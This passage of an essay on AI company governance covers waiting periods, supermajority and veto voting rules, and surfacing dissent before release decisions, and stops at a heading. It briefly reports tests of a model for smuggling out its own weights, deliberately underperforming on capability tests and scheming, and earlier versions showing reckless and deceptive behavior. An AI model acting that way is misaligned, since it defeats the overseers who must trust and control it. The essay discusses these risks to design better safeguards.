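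The terms of a review affect how far readers can trust it. For METR's assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether the missing material mattered to its findings. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had weaker protection, because Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but a veto still leaves the public wondering whether harsher reviews were blocked.

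The reviews appeared on October 20 and November 5, more than two months after the report. The report mainly covers models that Anthropic had already deployed, at least internally. Lerner and Tetlock's evidence suggests that people are most likely to defend what they have done when they give reasons after acting. Reasons that accompany a launch would be more useful, and the RSP requires a published risk analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. Even these can be late. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, alleges that Anthropic missed this requirement when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

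Explaining a decision carefully takes a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Opus 4 was the company's most capable model when drafting began, but Anthropic could give only limited attention to later models. Companies are unlikely to spend that long justifying every release, and one that did could replace a model before finishing its report.

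### A statement short enough to write before the launch

A better approach would be to keep the long report as a reference and write a statement of two or three pages for each major decision. Staff would start writing it before the company sets a launch date, knowing that a reviewer the chief executive did not choose will read it. At Anthropic, the trustees could pick the reviewer, since they already approve the company's external reviewers.

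In its statement, the company should name the best alternative it rejected, as *State Farm* would require of an agency, and give its reasons for rejecting it. It should put the strongest objection in words that the people who hold it would accept, then answer it or admit that it has no good answer yet. It should also disclose any threshold it has changed or earlier reason it has dropped. Any rating such as "low" needs a definition, preferably a range of probabilities, even though the numbers will be rough.

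Most importantly, the company should write down what would have led it to decide differently, and what it would have done instead. For example, it might write, "If outside testers had got past the biological safeguards in fewer than 40 hours, we would have limited the release to vetted laboratories." OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar rule on foreseeable conditions that would undo a justification, but Anthropic's list of required contents for Risk Reports has no equivalent.

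Skilled writers can produce a plausible alternative and a polite answer to an objection for almost any decision, but a specific condition written before the test results arrive is much harder to fake. If the testers then get through in 30 hours, the company has to limit the release or explain to its directors why it no longer accepts its own standard.

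## When is a waiting period worth its cost?

A company that has written down which test results would stop a release still has to wait for those results before it launches. A waiting period is a rule that sets a minimum time between proposing a decision and carrying it out. The two main reasons to have one are that decision-makers may learn something in the meantime or may calm down. The 30-day delay for new US agency rules also gives people time to comply. Decision-makers may have enough time to calm down but still learn nothing, so a company needs to know which of the two it wants.

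### Waiting to learn

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the economic argument for waiting to learn. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model in its simplest form. A landowner can preserve or develop a piece of land now, and will learn later which use is worth more. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it then, but development can't be undone. Preserving the land therefore has an extra value, called option value, which an owner will miss by comparing only the average benefits of the two uses.

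For an AI release, the option value is

E[max(release, hold)] − max(E[release], E[hold])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what the company can expect if it chooses after learning the truth, and the second is what it can expect if it has to choose now. The difference is never negative, because a company that learns something can always ignore it. The argument does not depend on disliking risk. It does leave out the cost of the delay, which can be larger than the option value.

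Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw. Releasing it gains the company 100 if it is sound and loses 1,500 if it is flawed. Waiting two weeks costs 4, and in that time reviewers catch 60 percent of flaws and never raise a false alarm. If they find a flaw, the company cancels the release and gets nothing.

| | Expected gain from a sound model | Expected loss from a flaw | Cost of delay | Expected value |
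|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 95 | 75 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait two weeks and catch 60% of flaws | 95 | 30 | 4 | 61 |
| Wait two weeks and learn nothing | 95 | 75 | 4 | 16 |

The review is worth 45 because it cuts the expected loss from 75 to 30. The delay costs 4, so the company is 41 better off by waiting. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning, here 45, from the net value of postponing, here 41. A company that reports only the value of learning will make every delay look worthwhile, because that figure leaves out the cost of waiting.

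A review that caught every flaw would save 75, so a review that costs 4 has to catch at least 5.3 percent of flaws to break even. The same test applies to any extension. A second two weeks that also cost 4 would be worthwhile if it found another 10 percent of all flaws, but not if it found only another 3 percent.

These results depend on the large loss a flaw would cause. With a loss of 1,500, the review would be worth having even if it wrongly stopped 40 percent of sound models. If the company could withdraw a bad model quickly and the harm came to only 100, the review would save 3 and cost 4, so the company should release at once and fix problems as they appear.

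The real numbers are much harder to get. Nobody knows the chance that a new model has a catastrophic flaw, and the cost of delay may not be fixed. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, both benefits and costs can be irreversible. A company that loses its lead during a long review, for example, may never recover it. The detection rate is the easiest number to estimate. Staff can plant known flaws in a test model, give reviewers two weeks and count how many they find. Real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones, but a review that misses most of the planted ones probably isn't worth a two-week delay.

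The land model also assumes that information arrives by itself as time passes. An AI company has to produce most of it by running tests, and can learn some things only by letting people use its AI model. This weakens the case for simply holding a model back and strengthens the case for releasing it first to a small group whose access the company can withdraw. That way, the company learns from real use and keeps most of its options.

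### Waiting to cool down

The best-known experiments on cooling down use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People often turn down very unequal offers even though it costs them money, apparently because they are angry.

In Grimm and Mengel (2011), *Let me sleep on it*, fewer than 20 percent of players accepted low offers when they had to answer at once, compared with 60 to 80 percent after a delay of about ten minutes. The players spent the delay filling in a questionnaire. Grimm and Mengel's 2010 working paper gives the results for 168 Maastricht students splitting 10 euros. Nobody accepted an offer of 1 euro immediately, and 66 percent accepted it after the wait. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite other bargaining studies with results in the same direction,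 including one in which time pressure made people reject unfair offers more often.

A much larger experiment had weaker results. In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) ran the game online with 1,250 people and let them change their answers after 24 hours. Rejections of an 8–2 split fell only slightly, from 43 percent to 39 percent, when players stood to receive cash, and from 28 percent to 21 percent when they stood to receive tickets for a few large prizes. The effect was probably smaller partly because these players had already answered before the wait began, whereas the Maastricht students had not. If so, a board that wants a waiting period to calm its directors should put it before the vote, because directors who have voted will be reluctant to change their minds.

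The calmer players may not have decided better. They earned a little more but stopped punishing unfair offers. In the Maastricht experiment, the first player's most profitable offer was an even split when the second player answered at once, but only 1 euro when they answered ten minutes later. A delay before a reckless release could therefore calm staff who ought to object, as could a hearing that can't change the decision.

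### Do waits stop people from acting on impulse?

Laws on buying guns provide evidence with far higher stakes. Many US states have made handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compares states that changed these laws between 1970 and 2014 with states that did not, and estimates that waits cut gun homicides by about 17 percent. It finds the same reduction in the 1990s alone, when a federal law imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not chosen one. Killings by other means did not rise to make up the difference. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 percent, but that result disappeared when the analysis allowed each state its own long-term trend.

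The homicide result is now in serious doubt. In *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) jointly estimated the effects of ten gun policies over the five years after each law took effect. They put the effect of waiting periods on gun homicides at about 1 percent, with only a 53 percent probability of any reduction.

The evidence on suicide is more consistent, though the size of the effect varies. Schell and colleagues found a reduction of about 2 percent, again with a lot of uncertainty. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) found 12 percent. A 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, summarized in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found about 5 percent. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without such a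 law, perhaps because some people who live closer avoid the wait by driving across the border. A company's waiting period would have the same weakness if executives could avoid it by calling a launch a "preview".

Both kinds of evidence come from settings unlike a boardroom. A gun buyer in a crisis acts alone, and the impulse may pass within days. Directors act as a group, usually with lawyers present, and are more likely to be under pressure from a launch date or a rival than in a passing rage. That pressure doesn't fade quickly. OpenAI's directors had already spent weeks discussing Sam Altman's dismissal, so two more days would probably have changed nothing.

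The students in the ultimatum game were reacting to someone else's decision, which makes them more like OpenAI's staff than its board. Grimm and Mengel mention that public authorities often announce bad news on a Friday afternoon so that people can't respond until Monday. OpenAI's board announced the dismissal on a Friday, but the weekend gave employees time to organize and did not calm them.

### Companies that decided faster and compared more options

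In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied eight computer companies in the mid-1980s and found that executives who decided quickly considered more than those who decided slowly, contrary to a common worry about speed. She and her colleagues interviewed every member of each top management team and timed one or two major decisions at each company, from the first deliberate step to the commitment to act. Four companies took six weeks to four months, and the other four took six to eighteen months.

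The fast companies generally considered more alternatives, and did so side by side. One that was short of cash pursued an alliance, a public offering, bank loans and venture capital all at once. When its preferred partner dropped out, it quickly made a deal with another and finished the whole process in three months. A slow company spent nine months on a single product option. When that failed, it had no alternative ready and needed five more months to find one. The fast teams also closely followed current figures, such as weekly orders and engineering progress, while one slow team spent about six months forecasting technical trends.

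A long wait can easily end in a hasty decision if nobody has planned how to use the time. At one company, the chief executive worked on a single plan for most of a year, and the rest of the team then rejected it. With the annual meeting less than a month away, he picked a new plan without consulting anyone and, in his words, "shoved it down their throats".

Eisenhardt also found that the fast companies performed better afterward, but she called this evidence "tenuous". Eight companies is a small sample, many other things affect sales, and executives at a successful company may remember their decisions fondly. She warned that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive could lead to fatal errors. The companies she studied also stood to lose mainly their own money if they chose badly, whereas a flawed AI model can harm people who had no part in the decision.

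Her study gives little reason to oppose a two-week safety review, because even her fastest companies took six weeks. It better supports using the two weeks well. A company could plan for a full release, a release to vetted users and a postponement at the same time, so that it would have a plan ready to carry out the day after a bad test result.

### A 24-hour review before internal use

AI companies have begun to experiment with short fixed waits. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, wrote that governance of the most advanced systems' internal use "appears absent". They recommended testing a model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, before staff start to use it. In early 2026, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, work as an agent more widely inside the company,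 according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. (IST is the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.)

According to Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel during the 24 hours. They tested whether the model could be used to smuggle out its own weights and whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also gave it a week's worth of real employee requests to coding agents and monitored its behavior offline. Anthropic judged the review successful and made an early version available internally on February 24.

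This was a sensible choice of tests. Anthropic can withdraw a model from its own staff within minutes, so most mistakes at this stage are easy to correct, but it can't recover weights that have already left its control. The delay is also short. If two weeks cost 4, as in the invented example, a day costs about 0.3, and the review is worthwhile if it catches even one flaw in 260. A review that easily passes that test can still be too short, since a second or third day might prevent far more harm than it costs.

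Because Mythos Preview passed, we can't tell from this episode whether Anthropic would have held back a model that failed, or for how long. IST reports that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic described involved earlier internal versions of the model. Anthropic called the final version "greatly improved" but said that reckless and deceptive behaviors did "not appear to be completely absent". Those incidents are a reason to put a waiting period before or during internal use, but also a reason to doubt that one day of testing is enough. Some problems appear only after many people have given a model long and varied tasks, which a one-day test can't reproduce.

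Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) does not require the review, so the company could drop it without amending the policy. The July 2026 version sets several deadlines for publishing or sharing information, but no minimum time before a model goes into use. Anthropic could therefore deploy a model the same day it finished its work.

While Anthropic has a clear lead, the policy commits it to delay a model that can automate AI research until it has a strong safety case. Tying the delay to evidence is better than setting a number of days, because the company can't satisfy the rule just by waiting. But the commitment also lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead, so the delay can end before anyone has learned whether the model is safe.

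### How long should the wait be?

A company should first find out how long it will take to run the tests that could change its decision. If outside testers need ten working days to attack a model's safeguards, a five-day wait is mostly wasted. If every useful result will be in by Thursday, the company has little reason to wait until the following week. Before the wait begins, it should name the tests and say who will run them.

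A fixed minimum wait is useful because executives with a launch date in mind will tend to feel they have learned enough. It should apply to the final version of the model, or at least restart after a major change, since tests of an earlier version may miss flaws in the one customers will get. A maximum is also useful, because without one, people who oppose a release can keep asking for one more test, and the company never has to admit that it has decided against the launch. Anyone who wants to extend the wait past the maximum should have to name the next test and explain how its result could change the decision.

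## How many votes should an irreversible decision need?

When a waiting period ends, the people in charge may still disagree. At most AI companies an executive then settles the matter, but a board that makes the decision itself needs a rule for how many directors must agree. Boards normally use a simple majority, but they might require a supermajority, such as five votes of seven, for a decision that nobody can undo. This makes a board less likely to approve a bad decision and more likely to reject a good one, often by much more than people expect.

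### Seven directors who are right 70 percent of the time

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem, which applies when a group has to choose between two options, one of which is right. If each member is more likely than not to pick the right one, judges independently and votes honestly, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each member is more likely to be wrong, the majority vote becomes almost certain to be wrong.

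Take seven directors who vote on releasing a model and who each judge correctly 70 percent of the time. A director then votes for a flawed model 30 percent of the time. If a release needs k votes, the two error rates are

false approval = Σ C(7, i) × 0.3^i × 0.7^(7−i), for i from k to 7

false hold = 1 − Σ C(7, i) × 0.7^i × 0.3^(7−i), for i from k to 7

where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i directors out of seven. The middle columns of the table give the results. The last two columns drop the assumption of independence, and suppose that half the time all seven directors simply follow the same staff report, which is also right 70 percent of the time.

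| Votes needed to release | False approval, independent | False hold, independent | False approval, shared report half the time | False hold, shared report half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Five | 2.9% | 35.3% | 16.4% | 32.6% |
| Six | 0.4% | 67.1% | 15.2% | 48.5% |
| Seven | 0.02% | 91.8% | 15.0% | 60.9% |

With independent directors, requiring a fifth vote cuts false approvals by about ten percentage points but raises false holds by almost 23. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the invented example used earlier for waiting periods, 5 percent of models had a hidden flaw, a sound release gained 100 and a flawed one lost 1,500. With those numbers, a simple majority does better if a hold is final, and requiring a fifth vote does better only once a flawed release loses more than about 4,400. But if a false hold only delays a sound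 model by a month, for a loss of 8, requiring five votes is the best of the four rules. A supermajority to release therefore makes most sense when the company can easily reconsider a refusal.

Better evidence helps more than a higher threshold. If better evidence made the directors right 80 percent of the time instead of 70, a simple majority would approve only 3.3 percent of unsound models and hold back only 3.3 percent of sound ones. That is only slightly more false approvals than the five-vote rule produces when directors are right 70 percent of the time, and that rule also holds back 35 percent of sound models.

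### Shared evidence and shared interests

Directors of an AI company judge releases far from independently. They read the same safety report, hear the same presentation and mostly can't run tests themselves. If the report misses a flaw, all seven directors are likely to miss it. In the table, requiring unanimity lets through 0.02 percent of flawed models when directors judge independently and 15 percent when they share a report half the time. Requiring more than five votes stops almost no additional bad releases but holds back many more good ones. A company in this position would gain more by giving two directors their own technical adviser than by raising the threshold.

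A shared interest has a different effect. Suppose the directors own stock and lean toward release, so that each recognizes a sound model 85 percent of the time but a flawed one only 55 percent of the time. They are still right 70 percent of the time on average. If release requires four votes, they approve 39 percent of flawed models and hold back about 1 percent of sound ones. Requiring five votes lowers the first figure to 15 percent but raises the second to 7 percent. The supermajority is useful here because it offsets the lean, as long as each director still judges separately.

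Anthropic's ordinary process already resembles a unanimity rule, because both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report. If each were right 70 percent of the time and their judgments were independent, both would approve only 9 percent of flawed models. But they read the same draft and work for the same company, so the real protection is probably much weaker.

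### What happens if the vote fails?

A voting threshold favors whichever option takes effect when neither side has enough votes. If a release needs five of seven votes, any three directors can stop it. If a release goes ahead unless five directors vote against it, the error rates swap, and the board lets through 35.3 percent of flawed models while stopping 2.9 percent of sound ones. Two companies could both tell the public that their boards decide releases "by supermajority" and run opposite risks. At OpenAI, the chief executive's decision stands unless the board reverses it, so a release the chief executive has approved goes ahead if the directors split evenly.

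A minority of directors should probably be able to start a pause, but extending it should take a majority. If any three of seven independent directors can pause a deployment, they fail to call a necessary pause only 2.9 percent of the time. They also call an unnecessary one 35.3 percent of the time, which is tolerable if the pause lasts a week or two but not if it lasts until enough directors vote to end it. The pause should therefore expire on a fixed date unless a majority renews it. Once a model has crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds, deployment should stay paused unless five directors vote to resume it.

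In a dismissal, a supermajority rule protects the chief executive, who often sits on the board and will vote against removal. Suppose that two of seven directors, the chief executive and a loyal deputy, are certain to vote no, and that the other five are each right 70 percent of the time. A chief executive who should be removed would be removed only 17 percent of the time if five votes were needed, and 53 percent of the time if four were needed. If the two interested directors had no vote and three of the other five were enough, this would rise to 84 percent. But the chance of removing a chief executive who should stay would also rise, from 3 percent under the four-vote rule to 16 percent. That is high for a decision so hard to reverse, so the board has good reason to hear the chief executive before the final vote. A company could also appoint its chief executive for a fixed term, so that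 the board has to vote for renewal and a divided board can't keep the person in office indefinitely.

Loosening a safety rule should take more votes than tightening one, say five rather than four, because wrongly loosening a rule is the more dangerous mistake. Executives could get around this by packaging a loosened rule with several tightened ones and calling the package an improvement. To prevent that, the board should vote on each change separately or treat any package that loosens a rule as a loosening. One drawback of the unequal thresholds is that four directors could adopt a badly designed test that later takes five to remove.

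### Why unanimity can increase both kinds of mistake

So far we have assumed that the directors vote honestly. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) asked how jurors would vote if they considered when their votes would change the verdict. Their argument applies equally to a board, with "release" in place of "convict".

Suppose a release needs all seven votes, and one director has seen a worrying sign. This director's vote changes the result only if the other six all vote to release. If those six are voting honestly, each has seen an encouraging sign, and together these outweigh the worrying one. So the director votes to release. But the others can reason in the same way, and then six votes for release no longer show that six directors saw encouraging signs.

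The reasoning settles where a director with a worrying sign is indifferent between the two votes. If sound and flawed models are equally common and the directors think both mistakes equally bad, such a director votes to release with a probability x that solves

0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3x)^6 = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7x)^6

The left side is the chance, when the model is sound, that a director sees a worrying sign and the other six vote to release. The right side is the same chance when the model is flawed. The solution is about 0.70, so directors ignore about 70 percent of their own warnings. The board then approves 19.2 percent of flawed models and holds back 48.3 percent of sound ones. Both errors are lower under a simple majority, at 12.6 percent each, and honest voting remains the best strategy. With strategic directors, a five-vote rule also does better than unanimity, approving 8.8 percent of flawed models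 and holding back 26.6 percent of sound ones.

Adding directors doesn't help. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant, and *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* notes that under unanimity the chance of a wrongful conviction never falls to zero, however large the jury. With the numbers used here, the rate of false approvals would rise toward 23 percent as the board grows.

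Few directors will do this algebra, but they may well act on a cruder version of it. A director who is uneasy about a model but sees six respected colleagues ready to approve it can easily conclude, "I must be missing something." This reasoning fails when a single warning should stop the release because the warning is so reliable or the harm would be so great. For example, a director who has seen a test in which the model copied its own weights to an outside server has no reason to defer to six colleagues who haven't seen it.

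### Letting people talk first

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three or six people, who needed either a majority or a unanimous vote to "convict". Under unanimity, many participants did vote to convict even though their private evidence pointed to innocence. Majority rule produced better decisions overall. When the groups could hold a straw poll before the real vote, most of the difference between the rules disappeared.

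A larger set of experiments had much the same result. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two thirds and unanimity, both in groups whose members all wanted the same thing and in groups with conflicting interests. The rules led to clearly different outcomes when members couldn't talk, roughly as the theory predicts, but free discussion greatly reduced the differences and improved decisions under every rule. People mostly told the truth, even when they could gain by lying.

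Directors who have already told each other what they know don't need to work out what the others' votes imply. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds discussion and the possibility of a mistrial to the strategic model of voting, and finds that honest voting under unanimity can then be sensible. So for an AI company, an hour in which every director states what they have seen probably matters more than whether a decision requires four votes or five.

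But directors, unlike strangers in a laboratory, have careers to protect. In *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) studied groups whose members gain personally from voting one way, whatever the group decides. For instance, an expert on a drug panel may want to avoid blame for approving a drug that turns out to have severe side effects. Under majority rule, the expert can exaggerate the evidence for the drug so that colleagues approve it, while voting no. In the experiment, an estimated 20 to 26 percent of participants used this kind of strategy under majority rule, compared with zero under unanimity. Groups that needed unanimity were more truthful, paid more attention to each other's messages and more often made the best decision.

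This is good evidence against treating majority rule as the safe choice in every case, but it doesn't favor caution as such. In the model, the option that needs unanimous support is the one that is personally risky to vote for. If directors mostly fear blame for a disaster, that option is release. If they mostly fear annoying the chief executive and the investors, it is blocking the release, and the same logic would require a unanimous vote to stop a launch, which nobody worried about catastrophe should want. It would be better to reduce the personal risk of voting against a release, for example by giving the chief executive no say in whether a director keeps the seat.

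### Stricter rules make people talk for longer

The threshold can also change how much a group discusses the decision. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 twelve-person mock juries drawn from real jury pools. Some juries needed all twelve votes for a verdict, some ten and some eight. Juries that needed twelve deliberated for more than two hours on average, and those that needed eight for about an hour and a quarter. Juries with lower thresholds tended to stop soon after they had enough votes, while those that needed unanimity went through the evidence more thoroughly and heard more from small minorities.

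Longer discussion doesn't guarantee a better verdict, but it may be more valuable for a board facing a launch date than for a jury, which has none. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can keep gathering information until enough members agree to stop. In the model, majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members, and stricter rules lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. On a board of seven, four impatient directors could end the discussion within ten minutes under a simple majority rule, but a five-vote rule would require them to persuade at least one director who still has questions.

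This benefit does not depend on the directors starting with separate evidence, so it partly answers the problem of the shared report. But the extra time has to produce new information. If the fifth director asks for a test that nobody has run, the board may learn of a flaw the report missed. A board that only rereads the report will probably make the same mistake.

### A veto that leaves room for an ordinary no

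Under unanimity, a director with mild doubts about a release must either block it by voting no or hide the doubts by voting yes. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, argue for a rule that lets each member vote yes, vote no or veto. The proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes. Each member keeps the power to block a proposal, but can also register a doubt without vetoing.

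In the seven-director example, directors who had seen only a mildly worrying sign would vote no, and nobody would veto. The board would then do as well as under a simple majority, with an error rate of 12.6 percent in each direction. If one director had decisive evidence, such as the test in which the model copied its own weights, that director could still stop the release alone. Bouton and colleagues prove that when members share the same goal, this veto rule is never worse than ordinary unanimity and is often better.

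*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016) compared the veto rule with a rule requiring unanimity. Groups used private clues to try to work out which of two colors was correct, and everybody earned money if the group got it right. When the two kinds of clue were equally reliable, groups with the veto rule made about a third as many mistakes as groups that needed unanimity. Nearly all the improvement came from rejecting fewer good proposals. When a single unfavorable clue should have settled the matter, the two rules did about equally well.

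Participants could not talk before voting, which probably exaggerates the advantage. A board that shares its information openly could reach the right decision under either rule. But directors often keep a vague worry to themselves, and a separate "no" gives them an easy way to reveal it. The experiment also tested a ballot that gave voters the same powers under different labels, so that the most obvious way to vote against a proposal was also the veto. Anyone who doesn't think carefully about such a ballot will block proposals by accident, so a company that adopts the rule should give the veto its own clearly marked line.

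### Holdouts, deadlock and the status quo

The members of the laboratory groups all wanted the right answer, but a member of a real board can use a veto to demand money or favors. The most notorious example is the Polish parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, where a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Nobles and foreign governments bribed deputies to do so. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one parliament passed any laws. A director of an AI company could similarly hold up a release until the chief executive agreed to a larger research budget or a friend's appointment.

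A director can more easily withhold a vote to win unrelated concessions under a unanimity rule than under a supermajority rule, where three directors have to cooperate to block a release instead of one. A company can reduce this danger further by limiting the veto. A veto could last fourteen days, require a written reason based on safety evidence, and end early if the tests the director asked for find no problems. The same director could not veto the same model again without new evidence. These limits would preserve most of the veto's value for a director with a real concern, but give little leverage to one who wanted a budget increase.

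Deadlock is less common than the arithmetic suggests. Seven directors voting independently under a unanimity rule would hold back 91.8 percent of sound models. But Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found in *The American Jury* (1966) that only about 6 percent of twelve-person juries failed to reach a verdict where unanimity was required, compared with about 3 percent where majority verdicts were accepted. Jurors discuss the case, and most eventually agree. This is only partly reassuring, because the side with more votes on the first ballot won about nine times out of ten. Some of the jurors who changed their votes must have heard a better argument, but others may have given in just to end the deliberations.

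Empty seats are a more mundane source of deadlock. If a rule requires five votes from a board of seven and one seat is vacant, the five votes must come from six directors. If each director is independently right 70 percent of the time, the vacancy raises the rate of false holds from 35.3 percent to 58 percent. This is a practical concern at Anthropic, where one of the seven seats was empty for months in 2026. Requiring two thirds of the sitting directors instead would lower the threshold to four votes out of six, but it would tempt a chief executive to leave a critic's seat unfilled. Requiring five votes and setting a deadline for filling vacancies seems safer.

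Critics are right that supermajorities favor the status quo, and for a release that is much of their purpose. This bias becomes a serious problem when the status quo is dangerous or keeps changing. If a board can't find five votes to release a model, thousands of staff and automated agents may still be using it every day inside the company. The same problem arises when a board can't agree on a replacement for an outdated safety test and keeps relying on the old one while the models improve. The voting rule should therefore state what happens after a failed vote. For a model release, it could freeze internal use at its current level, list the remaining tests and set the date of the next vote.

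## How can dissent be heard before the decision?

Discussion before a vote improves the decision only if people bring up what the others don't know, and groups are bad at this. A release meeting might include an engineer who saw a monitor fail, a lawyer who has read the largest customer's contract and a tester who ran out of time. They will tend to talk about the safety report that everyone has read. If the case for delay is clear only when someone combines their separate facts, the meeting can easily end in confident agreement to release. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, because each member holds only part of the evidence for the best choice.

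### Groups talk about what everyone already knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose one of three candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best on the full evidence. When every student had read all the evidence, 83 percent of groups chose that candidate. Other groups had the same evidence between them, but each student had read about only some of the best candidate's strengths. Only about 18 percent of these groups chose the best candidate, although they could have identified the best candidate by telling each other what they had read.

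Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had. The gap was about two standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that discussed more of their unshared information made better decisions.

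A fact that only one director knows is less likely to come up, partly because fewer people can mention it. Suppose each of seven directors has an independent 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all seven know has a 92 percent chance of coming up, compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to trust a fact more when others confirm it, and to discount new evidence against a choice they already favor.

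Most of these experiments used students, but James Larson and colleagues found in 1998 that teams of physicians diagnosing patients also spent more time discussing information they all had. A bigger limitation is that the experimenters design the evidence to mislead, whereas in a real company the evidence everyone shares will often point to the right answer. The eightfold difference therefore measures how badly groups do when they face a hidden profile, and nobody knows how often AI companies face one.

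### Playing the critic and meaning it

A common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on this in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) and found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation.

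A sincere opponent seems to work even better than an assigned one. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared people who held a minority view with people assigned to argue for it. The sincere dissenters prompted others to produce more original solutions. In a related study from the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a role-played critic mainly led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. These studies measured the ideas people produced, not whether they chose correctly.

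Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem with a hidden profile, meaning that members could identify the best candidate only by pooling what each of them knew. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference almost never found the best candidate. Groups that started out divided found the best candidate more often, even when no member had preferred that candidate at first, mainly because they discussed the evidence more intensively.

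An AI company should therefore look for real disagreement before it appoints a devil's advocate. It could privately ask everyone who worked on a model's tests whether they would release it. If any say no, it could invite one or two of them to the meeting. If nobody does, a devil's advocate is still worth having, provided they get the raw test results and enough time to read them.

### Who votes first, and who gets to speak

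When people vote one after another, early votes can discourage later voters from dissenting. Panels of outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs, and their members voted in turn until the FDA switched to simultaneous voting in 2007. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord found signs that members who voted later under the old system had followed the votes before theirs. Following a colleague can be reasonable, since a heart specialist's vote on a heart drug is useful evidence, but it hides the panelist's own judgment from everyone else.

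Suppose that sound and flawed models are equally common, and that the seven directors from the voting examples, who are each right 70 percent of the time, vote aloud in turn. If the first two misjudge a flawed model, which happens 9 percent of the time, a third who has seen a warning sign will reason that two favorable judgments outweigh it. The remaining directors will reason the same way, and the board will approve the flawed model unanimously. If the directors vote simultaneously and honestly, such a unanimous mistake happens 0.02 percent of the time. Voting in turn has a smaller effect on the overall rate of false approvals, which rises from 12.6 percent to 16.6 percent, but the board loses most of the information that a split vote would have given it.

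A board could copy FDA panelists, who explain their votes aloud after voting. Before the discussion begins, directors could also write down a tentative view and one fact they think the others may have missed. These notes should not count as binding votes. The chief executive should speak last.

The voting rule also affects who talks. For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker had 94 groups of five discuss how to redistribute income, under either majority rule or unanimity. Women generally spoke less than men. When women were outnumbered, the gap disappeared under unanimity, probably because the group needed every member's agreement. When women were in the majority, the gap disappeared under majority rule, while unanimity helped the outnumbered men. A lone safety specialist on a board might also get more attention under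 unanimity, though that situation is very different from the one the experiment tested. Unanimity also has the drawbacks described earlier, and a chair can get some of the same benefit by asking each director in turn what worries them.

### Two shuttle launches

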